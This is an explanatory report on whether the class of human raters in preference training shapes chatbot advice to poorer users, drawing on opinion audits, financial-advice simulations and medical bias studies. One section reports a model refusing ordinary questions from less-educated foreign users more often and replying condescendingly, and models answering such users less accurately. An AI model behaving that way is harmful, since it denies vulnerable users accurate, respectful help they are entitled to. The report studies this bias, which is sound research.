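Some developers also publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior" and links it to the aim of making AI that more people can understand and help shape. OpenAI has also trained reasoning models to consult its written policies directly, according to Lambert, so written rules can affect a model without passing through raters' choices.

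On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should also use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

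Attending to the car owner's circumstances seems to favor answer B, since she has said she has $140. But professional norms could favor A, because a financial adviser might well recommend an emergency fund and interest-free credit. The value of human agency could support an answer that explains both options and lets her choose. The five values don't determine which of these is best, so a person or a model still has to interpret them during training.

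The new version also drops most of its detailed style rules. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that style should now depend more on users' preferences. In principle, this could reduce raters' influence over tone, which Lambert considers a large part of what preference training affects. A user who wants blunt advice could get it even if most raters like a gentle opening, but the user would have to express that preference or the model would have to infer it correctly.

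OpenAI writes the Spec, which limits how developers and users can direct the models. The class perspective in a model's advice could therefore come from a small group of authors instead of a large group of raters. Because OpenAI publishes the Spec, outsiders such as debt advisers can object to specific sentences in it, which they can't do with a rater's unpublished choice between two responses.

The written rules are also an imperfect guide to how the models behave. Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Lambert points out that outsiders don't know how OpenAI translates the Spec into instructions for raters. They can't tell from the word "care" whether a rater would learn to check the car owner's bank balance or just to prefer a kinder tone.

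## Whose views do reward models and chatbots match?

Two audits that compared models' opinions with those of Americans got opposite results on class. In one, human feedback seemed to move OpenAI's models towards the views of richer and better-educated people. In the other, reward models came closest to the views of people with low incomes and little schooling. The results may differ partly because of how auditors turn a model's output into opinions, since even random answers can resemble the views of poor people.

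### Measuring the distance to an income group

Pollsters know how Americans in different income brackets answer thousands of questions, so an auditor can ask a model the same questions and see which group's answers it matches most closely. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA for this purpose in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns to family life. It also includes the answers of 60 demographic groups, including five income brackets and six levels of education.

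A group's answers form a distribution, the share of people who chose each option. To get a distribution from a language model, Santurkar and colleagues scaled the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and so on as the next piece of text so that they added up to 100%. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) instead asks a model the same question many times and counts its answers.

The alignment score measures how close the two distributions are:

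alignment = average over all questions of [1 − W/(N − 1)]

N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, found by multiplying each share of answers by the number of steps it moves along the scale and adding up the results. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if all the answers in one are at one end of the scale and all the answers in the other are at the opposite end.

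One of Pew's questions asks whether people worry about losing their job a lot, a little or not at all. In an invented example, a lower-income group splits 35%, 40% and 25% between these options, a higher-income group splits 15%, 70% and 15%, and a model splits 25%, 50% and 25%. Moving 10% of the model's answers from "a little" to "a lot" would match the lower-income group, so W is 0.1 and the score is 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95. Matching the higher-income group would require moving 10% from each end to "a little", so W is 0.2 and the score is 0.90. The higher score means the model matches the lower-income group better on this question.

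### Opposite results

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They classed four as base models, which had only learned to continue text, and five as tuned with human feedback.

| Model | Type | Match with incomes under $30,000 | Match with incomes of $100,000 or more | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | Base | 0.825 | 0.794 | +0.031 |
| j1-jumbo | Base | 0.828 | 0.797 | +0.031 |
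| ada | Base | 0.833 | 0.807 | +0.026 |
| davinci | Base | 0.801 | 0.777 | +0.024 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Tuned | 0.813 | 0.790 | +0.023 |
| text-ada-001 | Tuned | 0.709 | 0.698 | +0.011 |
| text-davinci-001 | Tuned | 0.716 | 0.710 | +0.006 |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 0.758 | 0.764 | −0.006 |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned | 0.692 | 0.708 | −0.016 |

The researchers describe a substantial shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. The shift on income is consistent but small. Every tuned model leans towards the poorest bracket less than any base model does, but only the last two match the richest bracket better than the poorest. Even the largest gap in favor of the richest, 0.016, equals moving about 5 in every 100 answers one step along a four-option scale. The pattern for education is similar, and text-davinci-003 scores 0.684 for people who didn't finish high school and 0.716 for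 postgraduates.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 matches the views of both the rich and the poor less well than davinci does, but the drop is larger for the poor. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003's predecessor, text-davinci-002, on a base model other than davinci. The poorest bracket's lead was 0.031 in AI21's j1-grande and shrank only to 0.023 in the tuned version, j1-grande-v2-beta.

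Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's tuned models best match groups that resemble the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. They don't conclude that the raters caused the match, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for its commercial models. Without income figures, nobody can check whether the InstructGPT raters were wealthy. According to the researchers' list of models, OpenAI tuned text-davinci-002 on example answers written by people, without a reward model. If so, raters' choices between pairs of answers would not explain why it matches richer people better.

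Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, audited seven open reward models directly. A reward model scores answers instead of writing them, so Elle gave each model a survey question with each possible answer in turn and recorded the scores. A standard formula then turned the scores into shares:

share of an answer = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Elle used 493 OpinionQA questions, calculated alignment scores as the earlier audit did, and ranked the demographic groups for each model.

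People with incomes under $30,000 and Southerners with little formal education were among the best-matched groups. The models ranked the income brackets in nearly the same order, with an average correlation of 0.91. Swapping two neighboring brackets in a list of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so a typical pair of models differed by about one swap. Their rankings of education groups were less alike, with an average correlation of 0.42.

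This is the opposite of what you would expect if graduate raters passed their opinions on to reward models, but these seven models are poor evidence about graduate raters. They learned from various public datasets, and at least one, Starling, comes from a project that used AI feedback, so its scores may partly reflect another model's judgments.

### What random answers would score

A model can match poor people's answers without having learned anything from them. In the job-worry example, choosing at random would give each option a third of the answers, which scores 0.95 with the lower-income group and 0.82 with the higher-income group. Random choice matches the lower-income group as well as the invented model did because that group's answers are more evenly spread.

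In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 language models. Many models tended to pick whichever option was labelled "A", so the researchers shuffled the options and averaged the results. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. Tuned models' answers varied more but were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest to real people, was nearer to the census than to an even split on only six of the 25 questions.

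They then repeated the analysis on Pew's surveys. The answers of every model they tested were closer to random choice than to the answers of any demographic group, and models generally seemed to match the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. Among income groups, people with low incomes had the most evenly spread answers. GPT-4's apparent match with the poorer raters in *Born With a Silver Spoon?* had a similar weakness.

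The same effect could explain much of Elle's income result. If a reward model gives similar scores to all the answers to a survey question, the formula turns them into nearly equal shares. Seven models with nearly equal shares would all rank the income brackets in the same order, so their agreement wouldn't be seven independent pieces of evidence. An easy way to check would be to see how random choice ranks the groups, but Elle's paper doesn't report this.

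The education result suggests that random-looking answers aren't the whole explanation. In all four of Santurkar and colleagues' base models, people who didn't finish high school had the highest score and postgraduates the lowest. If Elle's reward models were all close to random, they should have agreed about education as well as income. They agreed much less about education, so some of them probably had real leanings, although the audits used different sets of questions.

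### One training run could produce both results

A chat model can seem to match the views of the rich even when the reward model used to train it seems to match those of the poor. In the job-worry example, suppose the reward model scores "a little" 0.4 points higher than each of the other two answers. A developer uses those scores to train a chat model that starts out choosing at random, with the penalty strength β set to 0.1, as in the earlier car-repair calculation. Training then multiplies the odds of "a little" over each other answer by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55.

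| Source of the answers | A lot | A little | Not at all | Match with lower-income group | Match with higher-income group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-income group | 35% | 40% | 25% | – | – |
| Higher-income group | 15% | 70% | 15% | – | – |
| Random choice | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Reward model | 29% | 43% | 29% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Trained chat model | 2% | 96% | 2% | 0.72 | 0.87 |

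"A little" is the most common answer in both income groups and from both models, so the results don't show a shift from one class's opinion to the other's. The reward model's answers are spread out, which brings them closer to the lower-income group's. The chat model nearly always gives the same answer, which brings it closer to the higher-income group, whose members agree with each other more.

Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 99%, while people's opinions varied much more. For example, it gave more than 99% to approval of Joe Biden. This one-sidedness could explain why the model matched every income group's opinions less well than davinci did, and the poorest group's least well.

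It is unknown whether the models' answers actually shifted towards the views of wealthier groups. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the apparent shift could come from how models respond to the labels and order of the options. But they didn't run OpenAI's models on the Pew questions, because it would have cost too much. Santurkar and colleagues had also repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and reported that their results held. A better test would compare each model's most likely answer with the most common answer in each income group. Santurkar and colleagues made a similar comparison for political groups and found that text-davinci-003's answers had converged on the typical views of liberals and moderates.

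Elle emphasizes rankings, which don't show how far apart the groups are. For text-davinci-002, the scores of the five income brackets range only from 0.758 to 0.764, but a ranking would place them from first to fifth. The choice of reward model can affect the score much more than the choice of group. When Elle compared the seven models with all the participants in the PRISM dataset, their scores ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

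Both audits are also too old to show whose opinions today's chatbots match. Santurkar and colleagues tested models from 2023 or earlier, and Elle ran the reward models in 2024.

### Telling the model who is asking

If a reward model's scores reflect the wrong group's opinions, describing the right group in the prompt might help. Elle tried this for 12 traits, including income and education, in three ways: adding a short description, such as a sentence about last year's family income; telling the model to answer as a member of the group; and adding a survey question about the trait and its answer.

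None of the prompts reliably helped. The changes were statistically significant but tiny, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without the extra text. Similar prompts worked somewhat better on language models in Santurkar and colleagues' audit, which used 500 contentious questions. Most models moved closer to the group in the prompt, but the gaps between groups remained.

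A reward model that ignores a line about the user's income could push a chat model towards giving rich and poor users the same advice. But the car owner gives exact sums instead of an income group, and those might affect a reward model's scores even if a label such as "under $30,000" has little effect on how it scores opinions about robots or religion.

Elle also tested for stereotypes with BBQ, a question set that includes some questions about people of low SES. When Elle excluded answers that declined to choose, a reward model called Beaver scored the correct answer higher on 42.6% of the low-SES questions. That is worse than chance, but Beaver's rate across all groups was only about 45%, so the result is better evidence of a weak model than of a particular bias against poor people.

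### Whose choices do reward models predict?

Raters choose between answers, so a closer test is to see whose choices a reward model predicts. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine reward models on the PRISM dataset, in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from their own conversations with chatbots. The agreement rate is the share of answer pairs for which the reward model gave the higher score to the answer the person had rated higher. The disparity is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates.

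PRISM records education and employment but not income. Education disparities ranged from 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points and were statistically significant for only two of the nine models. Employment disparities ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 points but were significant for eight. Religion had the widest gaps, up to 16.1 points.

The disparities are hard to interpret because some groups are very small. Only three participants had "some primary" schooling, compared with 605 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. Since the disparity depends on the two most extreme groups, three people with unusual tastes could produce most of an education gap. The significance test also appears not to account for each participant having supplied many ratings, a weakness it shares with the original POPQUORN analysis. Employment is only a rough guide to class, because its categories include students and retired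 people.

Li, Fang and colleagues suggest that education gaps are modest because raters are spread fairly evenly across levels of education. But in surveys of OpenAI's and Anthropic's early raters, most had degrees. The two models with significant education gaps were both trained partly on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic's early work. Graduate raters could have influenced these models, but both also learned from several other datasets, and a significant gap doesn't necessarily favor graduates.

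The researchers also asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions in 50 words or fewer as an imagined member of a particular group, then scored the answers with a reward model. The scores didn't rise steadily with education. Among the education groups, imagined people who had completed secondary school had the highest average, −4.92, and those with vocational training had the lowest, −5.32. Imagined graduate degree holders scored −5.12. Imagined full-time workers scored −5.28 and homemakers −6.52. Because GPT-4o wrote all the answers, the differences may reflect its stereotypes of these groups more than what real members would write.

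### A repair that makes scores more equal

Li, Fang and colleagues propose a method called FaRM to reduce such gaps. It takes pairs of these GPT-4o answers, written for different groups, and retrains the reward model to score both answers in a pair alike. The training program minimizes:

(1 − λ) × average of (r(answer 1) − r(answer 2))² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)²

The first term penalizes score differences between groups, and the second keeps the model close to its original form. The setting λ controls the balance between them.

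FaRM cut the average disparity across nine traits from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points in a reward model based on Llama, and from 5.9 to 3.4 points in one based on Gemma. But both models got worse at recognizing good answers. On a standard benchmark, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 81.8% on ordinary chat and from 84.9% to 73.9% on harder chat questions.

Part of the improvement in fairness could come from this loss of accuracy. A reward model that scored answers at random would agree with every group about half the time, so it would have almost no disparity, but it would be useless for training. Li, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that with λ at zero, the ideal model would give every answer the same score. They report that agreement rose for some groups the original models had matched poorly, and could fall slightly for groups they had matched well.

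Equal scores also wouldn't solve the car owner's problem. If the reward model gave the emergency-fund advice and the plan for getting through this week the same score, training wouldn't steer the chat model toward either, even for a user who has $140. To help her, the reward model would have to give a higher score to the answer that suits her better.

### Dialect is not class

A reward model's scores can also depend on how people write. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models and reported biases against African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

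The study shows that reward models can be sensitive to wording as well as content. It isn't evidence of a class bias, because some speakers of African American Language are rich and most poor Americans don't speak it. But the lower-class chatbot users in Bassignana and colleagues' survey wrote longer prompts than upper-class users, so a reward model might also respond to wording associated with class. Testing this would require prompts that make the same request in the wording of different classes, with race and dialect held constant.

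### Opinions about debt are not advice

Even a reliable match on survey questions would reveal little about the advice a model gives. Only 45 of OpinionQA's 1,498 questions, about 3%, concern personal finance, so a model could match poor people's average score while giving very different answers from theirs on money. The finance questions also ask about feelings and habits, such as how often people worry about their debts. Whether a model matched poor or rich Americans' answers to that question, it could still tell the car owner to use a credit card she doesn't have, or to ask the garage about instalments.

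Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite research showing that the letter a model picks on a multiple-choice question may not match the answer it gives in its own words. Santurkar and colleagues say it is an open question whether the leanings they measured appear in ordinary conversation. They also found that the group a model matched best often changed with the subject. For example, text-davinci-003 matched liberals best overall but conservatives best on religion.

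A model can match a group's answers to each question without filling in a whole questionnaire as a member of that group would. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models complete whole census questionnaires, a simple program could tell the results from real people's forms more than 90% of the time. Useful advice for the car owner has to consider their savings, job and lack of a credit card together.

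## Do poorer users get advice that fits them less well?

Some models have given less accurate answers to people described as uneducated, and recommended fewer tests for patients described as poor. But the gaps differ greatly between models, and one newer model favored people of lower status. No study seems to have checked whether poor people could use the advice they got on their own questions, or traced a gap in advice to raters.

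If a model tells the car owner to build an emergency fund and use a credit card, its raters' class is only one possible cause. There are at least four others:

- She left something out. A model can't allow for her lack of a credit card if she never mentions it.
- The model picked up the advice in pretraining, when it first learned to continue text. Much published advice about money probably assumes that the reader has some.
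- The model stereotypes her. If she mentions a warehouse job, it may guess what she knows, wants or can manage.
- The model repeats a professional norm. Financial advisers recommend emergency funds to almost everybody.

These causes can overlap. For example, a model can learn a professional norm through pretraining text, the instructions for raters, or the raters' own ideas of good advice.

### A lifetime of following GPT-5.2

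For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults on Prolific to each write one prompt describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest their savings. The researchers kept 952 people's answers. Only 34% of the descriptions mentioned a dollar amount.

They then simulated 1,000 people who follow a chatbot's advice from age 22 to 89. Each simulated year has five steps:

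1. The program picks a set of prompts at random from respondents of similar age, income and employment status.
2. It replaces the ages and sums in the prompts with those of the simulated person.
3. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer.
4. A smaller model converts the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest.
5. The program draws the year's pay changes, job losses and investment returns at random, based on American data.

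Much of the advice was good. More than 20% of the respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30. Nearly all the simulated people also came to own stocks, mostly through diversified funds, and held a smaller share in stocks as they aged. When a prompt mentioned hardship, GPT-5.2 recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice overall.

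GPT-5.2 handled job loss less well. When simulated incomes fell by about half, it advised people to cut spending by a similar percentage, even if they had savings to draw on. Missing figures in the respondents' prompts don't seem to be the reason, because adding them all hardly changed the result. The cuts were smaller when the researchers wrote the whole prompt and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning. Choukhmane says in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that regular people don't write their prompts the way a finance professor does.

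The model also often recommended emergency funds. It mentioned ready cash in 84% of its answers, although only 6% of respondents had mentioned it. This resembles answer A to the car owner, but the cause is unclear. Pretraining text, professional norms and financially secure raters could all have contributed.

An example in the March 2026 version of Choukhmane and colleagues' paper shows how hard it is to judge whether such advice fits. A simulated 22-year-old earns $29,480 and has no savings. GPT-5.2 suggested saving or investing 15% to 30% of income, but added that $50 to $200 a month would be fine. The smaller model that converted this advice into numbers recorded savings of $6,633 for the year. That is the midpoint of the percentage range, and it leaves out the smaller amounts, which allowed for a tight budget and would come to at most $2,400 a year.

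### The $46,000 gap

To compare groups, Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation with prompts from one group at a time, keeping pay, job losses and investment returns the same. Respondents who got at least one of five test questions wrong were counted as having low financial literacy. On average, following the advice given to this group led to $46,000 less wealth at age 60, a gap of 4.1%.

The gap came from the investment advice. On average, GPT-5.2 advised the less literate group to put 1.64 percentage points less of their wealth into stocks, though it advised them to save slightly more. The gap was almost the same in the March version, but there the dollar difference was only 1.7 standard errors from zero, while the percentage difference was 2.8 standard errors from zero. The group comparisons used only GPT-5.2.

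A gap of 1.64 percentage points in the recommended share in stocks matters only if it persists for decades. Nobody would notice it in a single conversation, because GPT-5.2's recommendation typically varied by 6.5 points (the median standard deviation) when it received the same person's prompts five times.

Advice that leads to less wealth is not necessarily a worse fit. Stocks earn more on average but can fall sharply, so a person with little to fall back on may sensibly want fewer. If the less literate respondents asked for safe investments, the model may have given them what they wanted.

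Financial literacy is also different from class. The simulation matched prompts to people of similar income, so it mostly compares people who know more and less about finance, rather than rich and poor people. The sample included too few of the lowest earners, and the simulated people could not borrow. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well GPT-5.2 would advise someone who is $460 short for a car repair.

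An experiment in the study offers a way to separate what people write from how a model treats them. The researchers took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman." The recommended change in diversified stocks was 1.50 percentage points lower for women's prompts labeled female than for men's prompts labeled male. Of this difference, 0.96 points came from the prompt and 0.54 from the label. Race labels had no clear effect. The researchers didn't test labels for income or financial literacy, so the $46,000 gap could come from the questions people asked, the model's reaction to signs of inexperience, or both.

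Even if an income label clearly changed a model's advice, that would not show where the effect came from. Choukhmane suggests that the gender effect could reflect reasonable guesses about people's circumstances or biases from training data. The model could have learned either one from raters or from pretraining.

### When only the wording changes

Wording can affect the quality of an answer even if the prompt doesn't describe the user. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate each of a set of real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open models. Human checkers rated a sample of the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning.

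Spelling and grammar mistakes mostly didn't carry over into the answers, but weak organization and vocabulary did. The researchers scored several aspects of the prompts' fluency from 1 to 4. Each extra point raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect, so going from the lowest score to the highest on one aspect would add 0.12 to 0.42 points. The scores came from another model, whose ratings correlated with those of human judges at 0.55.

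Since the requests meant nearly the same thing, missing information is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The prompts also had no label such as "I am poor", although a model could still infer something about the writer from the English. But second-language fluency is different from class, and poorer chatbot users tend to write longer prompts, so their wording may put them at a different disadvantage or none.

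Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, collected Reddit and YouTube text from communities of different socioeconomic status (SES). They gave four models incomplete passages and compared the models' endings with the originals on 94 measures of language. The models adjusted their style only slightly, often produced a caricature, and were better at imitating people of higher SES.

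A model could learn this from pretraining, if it saw more text by better-off writers, or from raters who preferred educated prose. Comparing each model before and after preference training would help distinguish these two causes. The finding also concerns imitation, and the car owner doesn't need the model to write as she does. An answer in formal English could still tell her exactly what to ask the garage.

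### Jimmy from Texas and Alexei from Russia

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested how GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions after reading a short biography of the user. One biography described Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston. Another described Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'", and a third described Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little schooling and spoke imperfect English.

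The questions came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, and from 1,000 science exam questions in SciQ. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users than when given no biography. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy fell significantly for these users, but GPT-4's did not.

Jimmy and Sharon differ in much more than schooling, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies, some American and some Iranian, that differed only in level of education. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with refusals counted as incorrect.

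| Model and test | No biography | More educated American | Less educated American | More educated Iranian | Less educated Iranian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
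| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Education made no significant difference to GPT-4's results in this test, although a separate set of biographies of less educated people lowered its SciQ score by two to three points. Claude did much worse for the less educated Iranian. Llama's results followed no clear pattern. It answered more science questions correctly for the less educated American than for the more educated one.

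Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. For less educated Americans the rate was 3.0%, so low education alone did not make it refuse more often. The researchers judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. When a user named Alexei asked how to invest so that he would be sure to beat inflation, Claude replied in broken English that people in "my village" did not worry about such complicated money matters.

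In that reply, Claude seems to have played Alexei instead of advising him. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from role-playing the biography, which would be less likely if a real user mentioned leaving school at 16. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes in their biographies may exaggerate the results.

The questions have correct answers and stay the same whoever asks them, so neither missing information nor professional norms can easily explain the gaps. Stereotyping probably plays a part, but the experiment can't show whether it came from pretraining or raters. The researchers suggest both, and say that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs, which teaches the model to give less accurate answers to less educated users. In this account the problem is that raters know too little, while the usual worry about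 class is that they are too well off. The model would also have to connect a user's schooling with the kind of rater who liked an answer, which it could do only if the training prompts contained clues to the raters' schooling.

All three models are several generations old. The researchers presented the work at a conference in January 2026, but MIT's *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users* describes results from the same three models. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study on newer models.

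### Scans for the rich, priority for hourly workers

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) varied patients' incomes while keeping their symptoms the same. They had a model write 500 emergency-room cases and made 24 versions of each, one without social details and 23 with labels such as "high-income" or "unhoused". They then asked nine models how urgent each case was, which tests and treatment the patient needed, and whether to assess the patient's mental health.

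Across the models, the high-income label led to more advanced testing and the low-income label to less. In Qwen-2-72B, the high-income label raised the average by 0.22 steps on a four-step scale from no tests to advanced scans, equivalent to about one case in five moving up a step. The effect in the smaller Qwen-2-7B was less than half as large. Only four of the nine models showed any significant differences in testing between social groups and the unlabelled patients.

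The final study, published in 2025, expanded the test to 1,000 cases, 32 backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that the models again recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and no further tests more often for low-income ones. The difference in advanced scans remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting GPT-4o differently reduced its bias in 67% of cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, also found that income and insurance affected clinical answers more often than education did.

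A scan isn't necessarily better care, and a patient who has to pay for one may prefer a cheaper test. The car owner also needs advice that takes her bank balance into account. But income doesn't change what is wrong with a patient. A model can help a poor patient find an affordable scan without treating the scan as unnecessary, just as it can help the car owner find a cheaper way to get to work.

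In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) found a bias in the other direction. In October 2025 they asked a GPT-5 chat model to choose which of two patients should get scarce help, such as an early specialist appointment or a grant, and told it that both had the same need and expected benefit. Over 30,618 choices, a person with a high-status job, such as a banker or surgeon, had an estimated 30.5% chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical hourly or service worker, compared with 50% under equal treatment. Major donors and friends of the hospital's leaders were also less likely to be chosen.

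The order of the patients affected the model's choice more than their jobs did. The model chose the first patient 76.6% of the time, and the researchers corrected for this.

Gandhi and Balas compare two possible causes. Pretraining text could teach a model to defer to important people, as hospitals sometimes do, while later training against discrimination could teach it to favor people who seem vulnerable. The result fits the second possibility better. But people also write a lot in favor of helping those with less, so pretraining could have contributed. Later training also includes written rules and AI feedback as well as raters' choices.

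The two medical findings concern different decisions, so they don't show that newer models have reversed an old bias. One is about income and the care of a single patient, and the other is about occupation and a choice between two people. A model could give the banker more scans and still put the warehouse worker first in line. In both cases the labels changed while the medical facts stayed the same, so missing information is unlikely to be the cause of the differences.

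### An experiment that would isolate raters

To isolate the effect of raters' class, researchers would have to change only the raters. They could start with an open model that replies like an assistant but hasn't had preference training. They would collect real questions about rent, debts and repairs from people with little money, and have the model write two answers to each.

Two pools of raters would then judge the same pairs. One pool would be people who ran out of money in the past year, and the other would be people with several months' savings. The pools should match in age, race, country and education, and receive the same pay, time and instructions. The researchers would train one copy of the model on each pool's choices, with identical settings. Ali and colleagues used a similar design, but not to study class.

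Training is partly random, so two models can differ even if their raters are similar. To measure this, the researchers would also mix the two pools, split them at random, and train a model on each half. The effect of class would have to be clearly larger than the difference between these two models.

Finally, all the models would answer new questions, including several versions of the car owner's question. Reviewers such as debt advisers and people short of money would check whether the car owner could carry out the advice before payday, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The results would help distinguish between possible causes.

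| Result | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| The starting model already recommends the emergency fund, and both trained models do so equally often | Pretraining text, or the norms it contains |
| The model trained on secure raters recommends it more often than the one trained on insecure raters | Raters' finances |
| Every model stops recommending it once she says she has $140 and no credit card | Missing information |
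| Adding "I have a low income" changes answers to questions where income is irrelevant | Stereotyping |
| New instructions for raters change both trained models by the same amount | Norms in the instructions |

Several of these results could occur together, and the researchers could then compare their sizes. If raters' finances changed the advice in 2% of answers and a missing bank balance changed it in 40%, asking users for their balance would help more than hiring different raters.

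The experiment needn't be huge. Suppose that about half of all choices favor the emergency fund and that the two pools differ by 5 percentage points. Researchers would need about 1,570 independent choices from each pool to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance threshold. If each rater judges 20 pairs and judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, that number is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, giving about 4,550 choices. That is about 230 raters per pool, fewer than Ali and colleagues recruited in total.

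University researchers could run this test on a small open model. The developer of a commercial chatbot would have to repeat it with its own mixture of human ratings, AI feedback and written rules to learn how much raters' class affects that chatbot.

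## Should raters be chosen or weighted to match users?

If raters' class turns out to affect the advice models give, a developer could hire more raters who have been short of money, or give their choices more weight. Whether it should do either depends on what it uses raters for, which developers seldom explain.

### Three jobs for a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes three roles for raters. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. A rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, and the designers can overrule the rating. In the evidence role, raters know things the designers don't, so a surprising rating gives the designers a reason to change their minds. In the authority role, raters help decide how the model should behave. Even if the designers think the raters chose badly, their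 choices count because as a group they represent the public.

OpenAI's researchers mostly gave InstructGPT's raters the extension role. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favored candidates who agreed with them. Coyne argues that worries about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced in this role, because raters are supposed to stand in for the designers. If the raters' job were to guess what a well-paid researcher would choose, hiring people who have been broke would achieve little, and concerns about class would apply to the researchers instead.

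Class matters more in the evidence role, but how it matters depends on the question. Whether the car owner could get a wage advance within nine days is a question of fact, so a developer needs raters who know about wage advances. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can often see harms that outsiders miss. For factual questions like this one, a pool needs enough people who have been short of money to catch the mistakes, whatever their share of users. But if the question is what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a remark about saving insulting, the pool should mirror that community. Disagreement among raters may then accurately reflect disagreement in the community, in which case removing it would make the evidence worse.

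Experience of poverty doesn't make someone a reliable judge of every question, since poorer participants in Cheek and Shafir's experiments also believed that hardship toughens other poor people.

The authority role has the strictest requirements. Coyne compares a pool in this role to a "mini-legislature", which needs random, representative members and a developer willing to accept their decisions. A developer that recruits a representative pool but then drops everyone who disagrees with its researchers cannot claim that the public decided. Coyne warns that this kind of inconsistency can make the raters seem responsible for a model's harms while the developer keeps control.

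Majority voting can also be unfair to a poor minority. Coyne notes that people accept losing a vote more readily if they have a chance of winning others. Raters with little money could lose the votes on debt, rent and repairs.

Coyne recommends separating the qualities that raters judge and choosing a role for each. For the car owner, the division might be as follows.

| Question about an answer | Role | Whom to ask |
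|---|---|---|
| Could she do this before payday with $140? | Evidence about a fact | People who have recently had such a week, or debt advisers |
| Would people in her position find it condescending? | Evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of people in her position |
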